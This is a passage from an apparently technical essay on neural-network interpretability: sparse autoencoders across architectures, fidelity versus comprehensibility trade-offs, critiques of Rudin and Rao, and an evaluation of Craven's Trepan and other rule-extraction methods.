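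Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, although they read internal activations. They can be trained on any model that produces lists of numbers. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a study whose title states its finding. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An autoencoder could presumably find a feature that responds to "March", and the label "responds to March" would score well. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. Running the same method on a model of the same design with random weights is a sensible control.

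### From transformers to other architectures

Researchers developed most of the recent interpretability methods on transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens. Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size and update it with every token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests several transformer methods on these models, including steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the output, and the tuned lens, which translates the activations of an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. Most of the methods worked, and using the compressed state improved some of them.

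Sparse autoencoders are easy to apply to different kinds of model because they need only activation vectors. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether these autoencoders also find similar features in different architectures. They trained autoencoders on every layer of a Mamba model and of Pythia, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. They then matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

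| What Pythia's features are compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders for a Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders for Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a correlation of 1 appears even when only the autoencoders change. Retraining the transformer lowers the average by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so has twice as many candidate features for each match. Comparing individual neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity, so the number of candidates alone is unlikely to explain the high correlations.

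The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Two models that process the same text could easily share these features. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because they responded to the same theme with different strengths in different examples. The study is good evidence that the method finds many similar features in both architectures, but weaker evidence that the models process complex ideas in the same way.

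Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reports even closer agreement between a Mamba model and a smaller Pythia model, with 99.98% of Mamba features scoring near the top of the scale on Jaccard similarity. This measure divides the number of cases where both features are active by the number where at least one is. The result is surprising because separate autoencoders for the same Pythia model averaged a correlation of only 0.81. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but Jaccard similarity may not distinguish close matches from loose ones here, since nearly every feature scores high on it.

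Circuit methods need more adaptation, because a circuit is made of a particular architecture's components. Wang, Ge and colleagues looked in Mamba for an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In transformers, one attention head records which token came before each position, and another uses this record to find the token that followed "A" last time. Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers replaced parts of its recurrent state with values from an altered text and measured how far the score for "B" fell.

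The state in layer 17 mattered most. A short convolution, which mixes neighboring tokens, combines "A" and "B" and writes them into the state one token after "B". The strategy resembles the transformer's, but the delay is new, and Wang, Ge and colleagues could not explain it. They saw signs of the same delay when the task was to supply a missing name, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also studies. They compared the induction circuits qualitatively and did not measure how similar the two are.

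Applying a method to another kind of model sometimes requires changing the form of the features it extracts. In some recurrent models, each token adds to the state a matrix formed by multiplying two vectors. An ordinary autoencoder's features have the wrong shape to replace this update, so *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) also builds each feature from two vectors. A feature for a 128-by-128 matrix then needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

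Young replaced single updates in a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters with the matching feature. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this kept the model's output closer to the original than deleting the update did. The same test on a Mamba-2 model gave 88.1%. Beating deletion is a low standard, however. In one layer of the Qwen model, the median distance from the original output was 0.40 with the feature and 1.09 with deletion. In an earlier layer, the distances were 2.07 and 2.82, so most of the damage remained. On a Qwen model with about four billion parameters, the same training recipe did no better than chance. A method can therefore transfer to another architecture and still fail on a larger model of the original kind.

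Diffusion language models create a different problem because they fill in several positions of a text at once and revise them over many steps. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to these models, and *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies how circuits change when a model that writes one token at a time becomes a diffusion model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that many existing tests measure behavior by the predicted next token. One example is the logit difference used for the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. For a diffusion model, researchers would have to decide which positions and steps to score, and the circuit they find could depend on that choice.

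Even transformers now differ enough to complicate interpretability methods. Many recent ones use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. If the router picks 8 experts out of 256, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible selections per layer. According to the survey, changing an activation in one layer can change which experts are selected in later layers. The effect on the output then combines the activation's direct influence with the effect of using different experts. A researcher could separate the two by holding the selection fixed, much as Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, but the resulting circuit would leave out how the router selects experts.

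## Trade-offs among the four criteria

An extraction method that improves on one criterion often does worse on another. Some of these trade-offs come from the target model itself, so no method can avoid them. Others come from the description language or the way a method searches for a description, and a different language or search procedure can reduce them.

### The exact frontier for the small network

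The most familiar conflict is between fidelity and comprehensibility. The highest fidelity a description can reach depends on how large it is allowed to be, and the maximum for each size limit forms a frontier. Finding this frontier is usually impractical for real networks, because finding the best small tree is hard in general. For the small network from the first section, with all 32 input combinations equally likely, a few lines of reasoning are enough to find it.

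Suppose we limit the number of features a description may use, whatever its form. A description that ignores x5 gives the same answer to two inputs that differ only in x5. The network gives different answers in two such pairs, where x1 and x2 are both "no" and exactly one of x3 and x4 is "yes". The description must therefore be wrong once in each pair, or on 2 of the 32 combinations. Ignoring x3 or x4 causes the same number of errors. Ignoring x1 or x2 causes at least 4, because each of these decides the output in four pairs. As shares of 32, these error counts are 0.0625 and 0.125, which equal the influences that Blanc and colleagues' algorithm uses to choose its tests.

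A description that leaves out a feature can therefore agree with the network on at most 30 combinations. "x1 or x2 or x3" agrees on 30, so a description with four features can't do better than one with three. A description with only two features must ignore x1, ignore x2 or ignore all of x3, x4 and x5. Ignoring x1 or x2 causes at least 4 disagreements. Ignoring the other three also causes at least 4, because when x1 and x2 are both "no", the network outputs "yes" on four combinations and "no" on four. A two-feature description can therefore agree on at most 28 combinations, the same number as a description that uses no features and always answers "yes".

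The frontier is thus 87.5% for zero to two features, 93.75% for three or four, and 100% for all five. If the limit is on feature references instead, the frontier depends on the language:

| Feature references allowed | m-of-n rules | Single-feature tree | Conjunctive rules for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 93.75% | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| 5 or 6 | 100% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
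| 7 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With five references, the best conjunctive rules are "x1", "x2", "x3" and "x4 and x5", which are wrong only when x3 alone is "yes". Eliminating this error with conjunctive rules takes three more references, whereas m-of-n rules avoid this trade-off.

The frontier also depends on the distribution of inputs. If x1 and x2 are "yes" half the time and the other three a tenth of the time, the best fidelity is 75.7% with one feature, 99.3% with two or three, 99.6% with four and 100% with five. Two features are then an obvious place to stop, although the second doesn't improve fidelity when all combinations are equally likely.

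### Craven's fidelity curves

Craven plotted fidelity against tree size for his six classification problems. He let Trepan grow trees of up to 31 internal nodes and measured their fidelity on test examples after each new node. He then repeated the experiment with a version of Trepan that could test only one feature at a time.

On the word-stress problem, known as NETtalk, fidelity rose steadily with the size of the tree, so a user has to decide how large a tree to read. Craven considers this the clearest case of the trade-off. The tree for the exchange-rate network, by contrast, hardly improved after the first node, so a user loses almost nothing by reading the smallest one.

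The language of the trees mattered most for promoters, where a tree with a single m-of-n test had higher fidelity than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Craven points out that these plots count nodes, so they do not show the complexity inside each test. The promoter tree he prints suggests that the advantage would remain if feature references were counted instead, because its first test has ten and the largest single-feature tree has 31. However, this is only one tree, and the first test may be longer in others.

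The same printed test helps explain the result. It requires four of ten conditions to hold, but two of the ten specify different bases at position −12 and two specify different bases at −10. The test is therefore met when at least four of eight positions hold a suitable base. A tree that checks one position at a time has to continue until it has found four suitable bases or five unsuitable ones. This takes 125 internal nodes, even if each node can check for either of two bases, so the limit of 31 nodes rules out such a tree.

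These curves show the fidelity of the trees Trepan found, which may be worse than the frontier, the best fidelity possible at each size limit. In another experiment, Craven stopped Trepan from generating artificial examples, and fidelity on the heart-disease and promoter problems often fell as the trees grew. The frontier cannot fall, because a limit of 20 nodes allows every tree that a limit of 10 allows. The decline must therefore come from the method, which was choosing its later tests from too few examples. A rising curve may also reflect a slow search as well as a complicated network.

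Expanding the best node first did little to improve Trepan's fidelity. When Craven compared it with growing the tree one level at a time, the two fidelity curves were close on all six problems.

### Must a simpler description be wrong?

The trade-off would be unavoidable if no readable description could ever match its model perfectly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes this view and writes that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. Her reasoning can be set out in steps:

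1. The target model is too complicated for a person to understand.
2. A description that a person can understand is therefore simpler than the model.
3. A description that agrees with the model on every input is as complex as the model.
4. So a description that a person can understand disagrees with the model on at least one input.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a formal version of the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on some input. Otherwise, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

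The proof is correct, and it makes the third step true. But K(f) measures the complexity of the function regardless of which network computes it, so the second step no longer follows from the first. A network can be too complicated to read and still compute a simple function. For example, two m-of-n rules exactly match the network with 20 duplicated hidden units from the section on scalability. Rao also proves the matching positive result that any function with complexity of at most C has a perfect description with complexity of at most C.

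If the network's complexity is measured by its weights instead, the second step is true of nearly every large network, but the third is false, as the same example shows. The argument works only if "complex" has the same meaning throughout, so it applies only to models whose functions have no short description.

Rudin anticipates part of this reply, arguing that if a perfect explanation existed, the original model would have been interpretable. That is true of the function the network computes but not of the network itself, because nobody could have seen the two rules in its 20 hidden units without extracting them. She is right that the rules could then replace the network, but this would mean that rule extraction had succeeded.

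### Is the model's function complex?

This is hard to establish for a given network, because finding a short program shows that K(f) is small, but no general procedure can show that a short program doesn't exist. Rao therefore considers functions chosen at random. He claims that with n yes/no inputs, almost every function disagrees with every description of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits on at least a quarter of the input combinations.

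This is false for the longer descriptions in that range. A description that lists the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and gives the better constant answer for the rest is correct on at least 80% of all inputs, and it needs only about 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits. The calculation in Rao's proof works up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. This is still a strong result, because for n = 20 it rules out every description shorter than about 189,000 bits, far more than a short list of rules would need.

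However, a theorem about typical functions gives little information about typical trained networks, because trained networks are not random functions. A random function's outputs on some cases can't be used to predict its output on a new one, whereas a network that predicts new cases well has captured some regularity. A description of the network may be able to use that regularity, though it won't necessarily be readable.

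Rao also considers smooth functions of d numerical inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the description may be off by at most δ. The description can then divide each input's range into about L√d/(2δ) parts and store one value per cell. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 225 cells for two inputs and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

Those figures give a length that is always sufficient, but many functions need much less. A function that always outputs 3 satisfies the same smoothness condition, and one line describes it for any number of inputs. Rao also states a lower bound on the length for every such function, but the constant function is a counterexample. The proof mistakes the maximum possible variation of a smooth function within a region for the minimum. Some functions of many inputs are very hard to describe, but a network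 with many inputs need not compute one of them.

Low Kolmogorov complexity does not make a description readable either. Rao treats it as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, but a program of a few lines can generate numbers that look random, and reading it would hardly help someone guess the next number. Checking whether an odd number of 20 inputs are "yes" takes one English sentence to describe, but a decision tree that tests one feature per node needs about a million nodes to do it. The theorem concerns only program length, which is different from both tree size and ease of understanding.

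### How wrong is "wrong"?

Even where the argument applies, it shows only that there is at least one disagreement. With 50 yes/no inputs, that could mean a single input combination out of about 10¹⁵.

A description simpler than the network's function can still have perfect measured fidelity if the inputs on which the two differ never occur. Suppose x3, x4 and x5 are never "yes" in practice. The rule "x1 or x2" then has a fidelity of 100%. Examples like this refute Rao's claim that a simpler description must have a positive error even when the error is averaged over a distribution of inputs. His proof assumes that correcting the answers on inputs that never occur would take only a little extra information, but it may take as much as the simpler description saved.

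Rao concludes that no regulation can allow unrestricted AI and also guarantee readable explanations with negligible error. This is plausible as a claim about all possible systems, since unrestricted AI would include systems with very complex functions. It does not rule out a short, accurate description of a particular hospital's network.

Rudin's practical worry is about much larger errors. She argues that if an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This is too strong as an objection about outputs, because anyone with access to both can run them on the case at hand and see whether they agree, and calibrated estimates can identify the leaves where disagreement is common. A low fidelity score also doesn't mean that the model predicts badly.

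Her objection is stronger when it concerns reasons. She gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation that refers to race could predict the model's outputs fairly accurately but be wrong about how the model reaches them. Comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's would not reveal this mistake. The pressure for short descriptions also encourages it, because one correlated feature can replace several that the model uses.

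Rudin proposes replacing the opaque model with a readable one. COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts, calculates the risk of re-arrest from over 130 factors. She reports that three short rules about age, sex and prior offenses are about as accurate as COMPAS. Where such rules exist, courts can adopt them and avoid the conflict between fidelity and readability. Like any substitute model, though, the rules do not explain decisions courts have already made with COMPAS.

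### A general method with provable rules

Scalability and generality conflict because a method that assumes more about its target can skip more of the search. Craven observed that the most general methods of his time tended to scale worst, and he contrasted two methods published in 1995.

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, describes the more general one, validity interval analysis. It handles numerical inputs and hidden units that are only partly on, and it needs no special training. It does require the network's weights and activation functions that never decrease. It tests a proposed rule by looking for a contradiction:

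1. Give every unit an interval of possible activations. The rule's conditions fix the intervals of the inputs.
2. Assume that the network gives the opposite answer to the one in the rule.
3. Work forward through the layers, calculating the smallest and largest activation that each unit could have.
4. Work backward, removing activations in earlier layers that would be impossible given the later ones.
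5. Repeat both passes. If no activation remains possible for some unit, the opposite answer can never occur, and the rule is proven.

For the small network, the rule that the output is "yes" if x1 is "yes" can be proved by contradiction. A "no" output requires a weighted sum of at most 4.5, but x1 alone contributes 7.1, so the rule holds for every value of the other inputs. The rule that x3 alone is enough remains unproven. The backward pass limits x1 to at most (4.5 − 2.5)/7.1 = 0.28, but values below that limit are still possible, so there is no contradiction.

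Thrun found rules by starting from single points and gradually widening the intervals around them for as long as the analysis could still prove the result. He applied this to a network that predicted whether a position would make a five-joint robot arm hit its table. One rule was that the arm is safe if its second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and its third at no more than 27.3. It covers 17.1% of all joint positions and uses only two of the ten possible limits.

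Most rules were much narrower:

| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough on average to cover more than half of the positions, which does not fit these figures. In the table, each of the first ten rules added about 3 percentage points of coverage, while each of the last 9,000 added about 0.0025 points. Every rule matches the network exactly, but a reader would need far more than 10,000 rules to know what the network does in every position.

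Part of this length comes from the rule language. Each rule describes a box with straight sides, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite set of boxes can fill the space on both sides. The analysis also makes some rules narrower than necessary. It examines each layer of weights separately and can lose information about how hidden units vary together. It may therefore fail to exclude a combination of activations that no real input produces, and so fail to prove a correct rule.

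The method requires a lot of computation because every bound requires solving a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under a set of limits. Thrun's network had four input, five hidden and four output units. One forward and backward pass takes 36 linear programs, because it calculates two bounds for each unit on both sides of each layer of weights, and testing one rule may take several passes. He reports reasonable running times on larger networks too, but warns that searching for rules without knowledge of the problem can take very long. He also concludes that "neural networks are their own best description", and doubts that compact and accurate rules exist for arbitrary networks.

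### A fast method with narrow requirements

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer accept much stricter requirements. They assume yes/no inputs, coded as −1 and +1, and units that are nearly fully on or off. Each unit then behaves roughly like an m-of-n test, and they look for the test whose ideal weights are closest to the unit's actual weights.

In this coding, the template for an m-of-n test sets each of the n weights for its conditions to p or −p and the other weights to zero. The bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, is (1 + n − 2m)p, and the unit turns on when the total is above zero. For each choice of m and n, the closest template uses the n weights largest in absolute value, so the method doesn't have to try other sets of conditions. It can also skip any template whose bias has the wrong sign. This leaves 30 templates out of 393,660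 possible tests with ten inputs, and 110 out of more than 46 billion with twenty.

The method then calculates the best p for each template. If the unit's bias is b and S is the sum of its n largest weights without their signs,

p = (S + (1 + n − 2m)b) / (n + (1 + n − 2m)²).

In the new coding, the small network has weights of 3.55, 3.55, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 and a bias of 6.35. The closest template is 1-of-{x1, x2, x3}, with p about 3.0, though x4 or x5 would fit equally well in place of x3. The squared distance between the template and the network's weights is 9.8% of the squared length of those weights. The rule agrees with the network on 93.75% of the combinations, so it lies on the frontier for three features, but the method did not find the perfect description.

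This is because no single m-of-n test matches this network without listing a condition twice. Alexander and Mozer also offer a richer language, in which a rule can join an m-of-n test to a list of alternatives. It can describe the network exactly, as "x1, or x2, or 2-of-{x3, x4, x5}". The search then needs 150 templates for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty, so it takes longer with the more expressive language but still takes little time.

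Their results on real data show that simplicity can reduce accuracy. For promoters, they extracted one rule, which requires five of 13 bases. It was right on 87.6% of test cases, compared with 94.2% for the networks. This difference in accuracy means that the rule must disagree with the networks on at least 6.6% of cases, so its fidelity is at most 93.4%. On congressional votes and breast-cancer diagnoses, the rules and the networks were almost equally accurate.

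Alexander and Mozer acknowledge that Towell and Shavlik's slower method gave more accurate rules for promoters, at 93% to 96%. But that method produced five rules, which were weighted sums of up to seven groups of conditions. A biologist who wants the general idea might reasonably prefer the single rule.

### Does Trepan escape the conflict?

Craven designed Trepan to be general and scalable, and it largely is. It needs only answers to queries, and its running time per node is polynomial in the number of features.

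Trepan gives up proof that its rules match the model on every input they cover, which makes it more scalable and general. Craven's earlier rule-extraction algorithm used subset queries, which test whether the model gives the same class to every input in a region. Validity interval analysis can answer these queries for a neural network. For Trepan, Craven switched to membership queries, which return the model's answer on one input. They take less computation, work on almost any model, and avoid the problem of proving only rules that are too narrow.

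If Thrun's analysis proves a rule, the rule has no exceptions anywhere in its region. With Trepan, if the network gives the same answer on 10,000 fresh examples that reach a leaf, a user can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.03% of such cases. This is good enough for most purposes if the examples resemble real cases, but not for an engineer who must rule out even a rare collision between a robot and its table.

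Trepan provides no information about the network's internals. For future work, Craven suggests that the weights could supply higher-level features for the tree's tests, and that a mixture of unit-by-unit and query-based extraction might suit networks initialized from expert rules. Either change would tie the method to particular kinds of model and so reduce its generality.

The two approaches can also be combined. Thrun suggests using a decision-tree learner to propose rules and validity interval analysis to check them, and according to Craven the analysis can handle m-of-n rules. Someone could run Trepan first and then try to prove its most important leaves. The search would be fast, and only a few rules would need the slow check. The combination works only for networks whose weights are available, and an unproven leaf might still be correct.

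### Sparsity and reconstruction error

Sparse autoencoders involve the same exchange between fidelity and size. An autoencoder approximates a list of activations a by a sum of features:

â = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features. One common form of training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features for a person to read but makes the reconstruction worse.

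Suppose an activation combines five features in perpendicular directions with strengths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The squares of the strengths add up to 86, and dropping a feature adds its square to the error. The smallest possible errors are:

| Active features | Smallest error, as a share of 86 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% |
| 2 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0% |

The penalty does not reach this frontier. With λ = 3, the best solution lowers every strength by 1.5 and drops any feature that would fall below zero. Three features stay active, but they are weaker than they should be, so the error is 10.2% instead of 2.3%. Methods that keep a fixed number of the strongest features avoid this loss. As with Trepan's curves, the method itself can cause part of an apparent trade-off.

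*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports recent agreement figures for a related method. Its adapters closed between 83% and 98% of the gap in agreement between the original model and direct retraining, depending on how many features were active. By this measure, limiting the number of active features reduced agreement only a little.

Comparisons of the number of active features with reconstruction error need to stay within one target model. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had both more active features and a higher error than the one for Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The activations of a much larger model are probably harder to reconstruct, so this difference doesn't show that extra features make the reconstruction worse.

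A larger autoencoder can improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error by storing more features, but it takes more compute to train. If the first two features in the example often occur together with strengths of 8 and 4, the autoencoder can store that combination as one feature. A single active feature then reduces the error to 7.0%, which previously took two. But if the model uses the two features separately, merging them misdescribes how it works. This resembles the memorized feature in Olah's toy case, which gave the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. Sparsity and reconstruction error can therefore both improve while internal faithfulness gets worse.

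## What direct measurement shows and what the range of models shows

Craven evaluated Trepan on all four of his criteria. He measured fidelity directly, and comprehensibility through the size of the trees. He had no such figure for scalability or generality. Instead, he took Trepan's success on a range of problems and models, some of them large for the time, as indirect evidence.

Fidelity is estimated from a sample of cases, and generality from a sample of models. Craven had between 303 and 20,000 cases for each classification problem, but models for only eight problems. A fidelity figure can therefore be precise for one network and still be a poor guide to the method's fidelity to another.

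### The six classification problems

Six of the eight problems were classification tasks:

| Problem | Examples | Features | Classes | Units in the model | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 64 | 2 | 105.0 | 2,641 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 2 | 37.5 | 267 |
| Stress in English words | 5,438 | 7 | 5 | 205.5 | 2,342 |
| Promoters in DNA | 468 | 57 | 2 | 238.5 | 2,277 |
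| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 23 | 3 | 942.0 | 10,839 |
| Party of members of Congress | 435 | 15 | 2 | 52.0 | 673 |

The last two columns are averages over the several models Craven trained for each problem. He divided each data set into ten parts (four for protein-coding DNA), trained on all but one part and tested on the part left out. He repeated this until he had tested on every part.

For five of the problems, Craven's target models were single networks with at most one hidden layer. He used the training data to choose among 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden units. For the telephone-fault problem, he used ensembles of 20 networks. A program called Addemup built the networks from the rules of an expert system and altered their structure by genetic search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far.

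Trepan grew each tree to at most 31 internal nodes. It then returned the version that agreed best with the network on a tenth of the training data, which Craven had set aside for this purpose. The test results, in percent, were:

| Problem | Networks' accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | ID2-of-3+'s accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
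| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |

The networks were the most accurate on all six problems. Trepan's trees came second on five, and were significantly more accurate than the trees of both conventional learners on protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. ID2-of-3+ did significantly better than Trepan on word stress, which Craven attributes largely to the limit of 31 nodes.

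The table also shows roughly how much of the networks' advantage the extracted trees keep. For heart disease, the networks beat the better conventional learner by 8.3 points and Trepan's trees beat it by 7.0, so the trees keep 84% of the advantage. For the other four problems where Trepan came second, they keep between 36% and 57%.

Fidelity ranges from 89.1% to 96.8%, although Craven gives 97.7% for the Congress problem in his summary of the chapter. He suggests that fidelity is low for promoters because the networks give significant weight to many of the 57 positions, so only a fairly large tree could describe them well.

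Craven and Shavlik's earlier paper covers four of the problems in the thesis, with fidelity from 85.7% for promoters to 95.9% for Congress. The networks' accuracy figures are the same in both, but the earlier version of Trepan used fewer examples per node and stopped at 15 internal nodes. Its fidelity was lower on all four problems, by 0.9 to 3.4 points. Each set of results therefore applies to a particular version of Trepan with particular settings.

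### From eight problems to a class of models

The other two problems are the exchange-rate and elevator networks, where fidelity was about 80% and 90%. The argument from all eight problems to Trepan's generality has three steps:

1. Trepan worked on the models for these eight problems.
2. These models represent the class of models that take a list of feature values and give answers that someone can sort into categories.
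3. So Trepan works on that class.

The argument for scalability is the same, with large models as the class.

Whether Trepan "worked" depends on a threshold, and Craven did not set one in advance. If success means at least 85% fidelity, Trepan succeeded on seven of the eight problems. At 90% it succeeded on four, and at 95% on two. (This counts the elevator network at 89.4%, its figure for the kind of traffic Trepan learned from.)

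Suppose all eight problems count as successes and Craven drew them at random. If Trepan failed on 31% of such problems, it would succeed on eight in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. So at 95% confidence, eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. With four failures out of eight, the upper limit is 81%. It takes 29 straight successes to rule out a failure rate above 10%, and 59 to rule out one above 5%.

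When the data are split into ten parts, any two training sets for the same problem share eight ninths of their examples, so the ten resulting networks are closer to repeats of one case than to separate cases. The classification experiments alone involved 54 networks or ensembles, and counting these instead of problems would make the sample look larger than it is.

### How the models were chosen

Craven chose the six classification problems because networks predict better than conventional trees on them. He also left one recorded vote out of the Congress data to make that problem harder.

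This selection is sensible, but it limits the results to problems where networks have an advantage. It probably didn't inflate the fidelity figures, since a function that conventional learners fail to find in the data may be harder than average to describe with a tree.

Some of the networks were simpler than the averages suggest. A promoter network has 228 inputs, one for each of the four bases at each of 57 positions, and one output unit. Among the sizes Craven tried, only one set of ten networks matches the averages and standard deviations he reports. In that set, four networks have no hidden units, and the others have 5, 10, 10, 10, 20 and 40. The same calculation shows that four of the heart-disease networks and one of the word-stress networks also had no hidden units.

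Nine of the 44 single networks consisted only of weighted sums passed through a fixed function, like the small network from the first section. Such models are much easier to read than networks with hidden layers, and m-of-n tests are a natural way to approximate them. Results on them are weak evidence about the models people most need extraction for.

All the target models were neural networks or ensembles of them. Craven says Trepan can also describe nearest-neighbor classifiers, but his experiments do not include one.

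The exchange-rate and elevator networks are stronger evidence. Other researchers had built them without rule extraction in mind, so nobody could have made them easy to describe, even unintentionally. Unlike the classification networks, both have linear output units, and the exchange-rate network's hidden units use a different activation function. As far as Craven knew, nobody had applied a rule-extraction method to independently developed networks before.

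Fidelity for these two networks was lower than the average of 92.7% for the classification problems. With only two networks and tasks of a different kind, it is hard to know why. The two networks are also not a random sample of existing networks, since Weigend himself suggested trying Trepan on the exchange-rate network.

### Size varied together with everything else

The largest models differed from the smallest in more than size, which further weakens the inference to scalability. The telephone ensembles had about 40 times as many weights and biases as the heart-disease networks. They were also the only ensembles, the only models built from expert rules and the only ones with three classes.

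Across the six problems, the rank correlation between the number of weights and fidelity is −0.54. With only six points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Even a reliable correlation would not by itself show that size affects fidelity. When Craven stopped Trepan from generating artificial examples, fidelity for the largest models, those for telephone faults, rose from 89.3% to over 95%, so their low score came at least partly from those examples.

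Craven could have separated the effect of network size from that of the task with little extra work. He had already trained networks of five sizes on five of the problems when choosing the number of hidden units. Extracting trees from all of them would have let him compare networks of different sizes on the same problem, such as promoter networks with 229 and 9,201 parameters.

Completed runs at a few sizes do not show how fast a method's running time grows. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps for n inputs finishes easily with 20 inputs, which take about a million steps, but 60 inputs would take about 10¹⁸. To distinguish such a method from one that scales well, we need running times at several sizes, which Craven did not report.

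### What analysis can prove without experiments

Some questions about generality and scalability can be answered from how a method works, without testing it on a sample of models. Craven and Shavlik argue that Trepan is general because it only queries its target, and this is sound as a claim about where Trepan can run. They support their claim of scalability by demonstrating the method on large networks.

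For the same reason, Trepan returns the same tree when a network grows without changing its function, provided the random choices are the same, so measuring the tree's length as the network grows in this way would add nothing.

Analysis can also disprove a general claim. By a counting argument like Rao's, for nearly all functions of 20 yes/no inputs, no tree of up to 31 m-of-n tests matches the function on more than 55% of the input combinations. A large enough network can compute any of these functions, so Trepan must fail on some networks in the class.

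To find out how often Trepan fails on the networks people actually train, though, someone has to sample them.

### Enlarging a network while its function stays fixed

Experiments are also useful for measuring running time, and for methods that read the weights. A direct test of scalability would change the size of a network and nothing else. For a network with one hidden layer, an exact construction is available:

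1. Choose a whole number k.
2. Replace every hidden unit with k copies that have the same incoming weights and threshold.
3. Divide every weight from a hidden unit to an output unit by k.

The k copies together contribute exactly what the original unit did, so the outputs are the same for every input. A researcher can then run the extraction method for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with fixed settings, and record the running time, the length of the description and its fidelity. Suppose the time T grows as a power of the number of weights W:

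T = cWᵇ, so log T = log c + b log W.

On a plot of log T against log W, the points then lie on a line with slope b. A slope of 1 means that doubling the weights doubles the time. If the slope keeps increasing with W, the growth may be exponential.

For Trepan, only the time per query should increase, whereas a unit-by-unit method should also produce more rules. A method that deletes exact duplicates might pass this test and still do badly on real large networks. A harder version would use larger networks trained to imitate the outputs of a small one. Adding inputs with zero weights could test the effect of the number of features.

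*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes software that compiles a simple program into a network's weights, which provides another source of suitable models. The software is meant to create benchmarks where researchers already know the correct explanation. In principle, researchers could also compile the same program into networks of several sizes.

Recent studies vary size more systematically than Craven did, but they usually keep the task fixed instead of the function. Two models can do the same task equally well and compute different functions. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) extracts circuits for modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, from six language models. Four of its results are:

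| Model | Connections in the circuit | Behavior preserved | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 341 | 0.97 | 180 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,847 | 0.91 | 1,260 |
| Llama-7B | 3,412 | 0.87 | 4,520 |
| Llama-70B | 8,923 | 0.82 | 28,400 |

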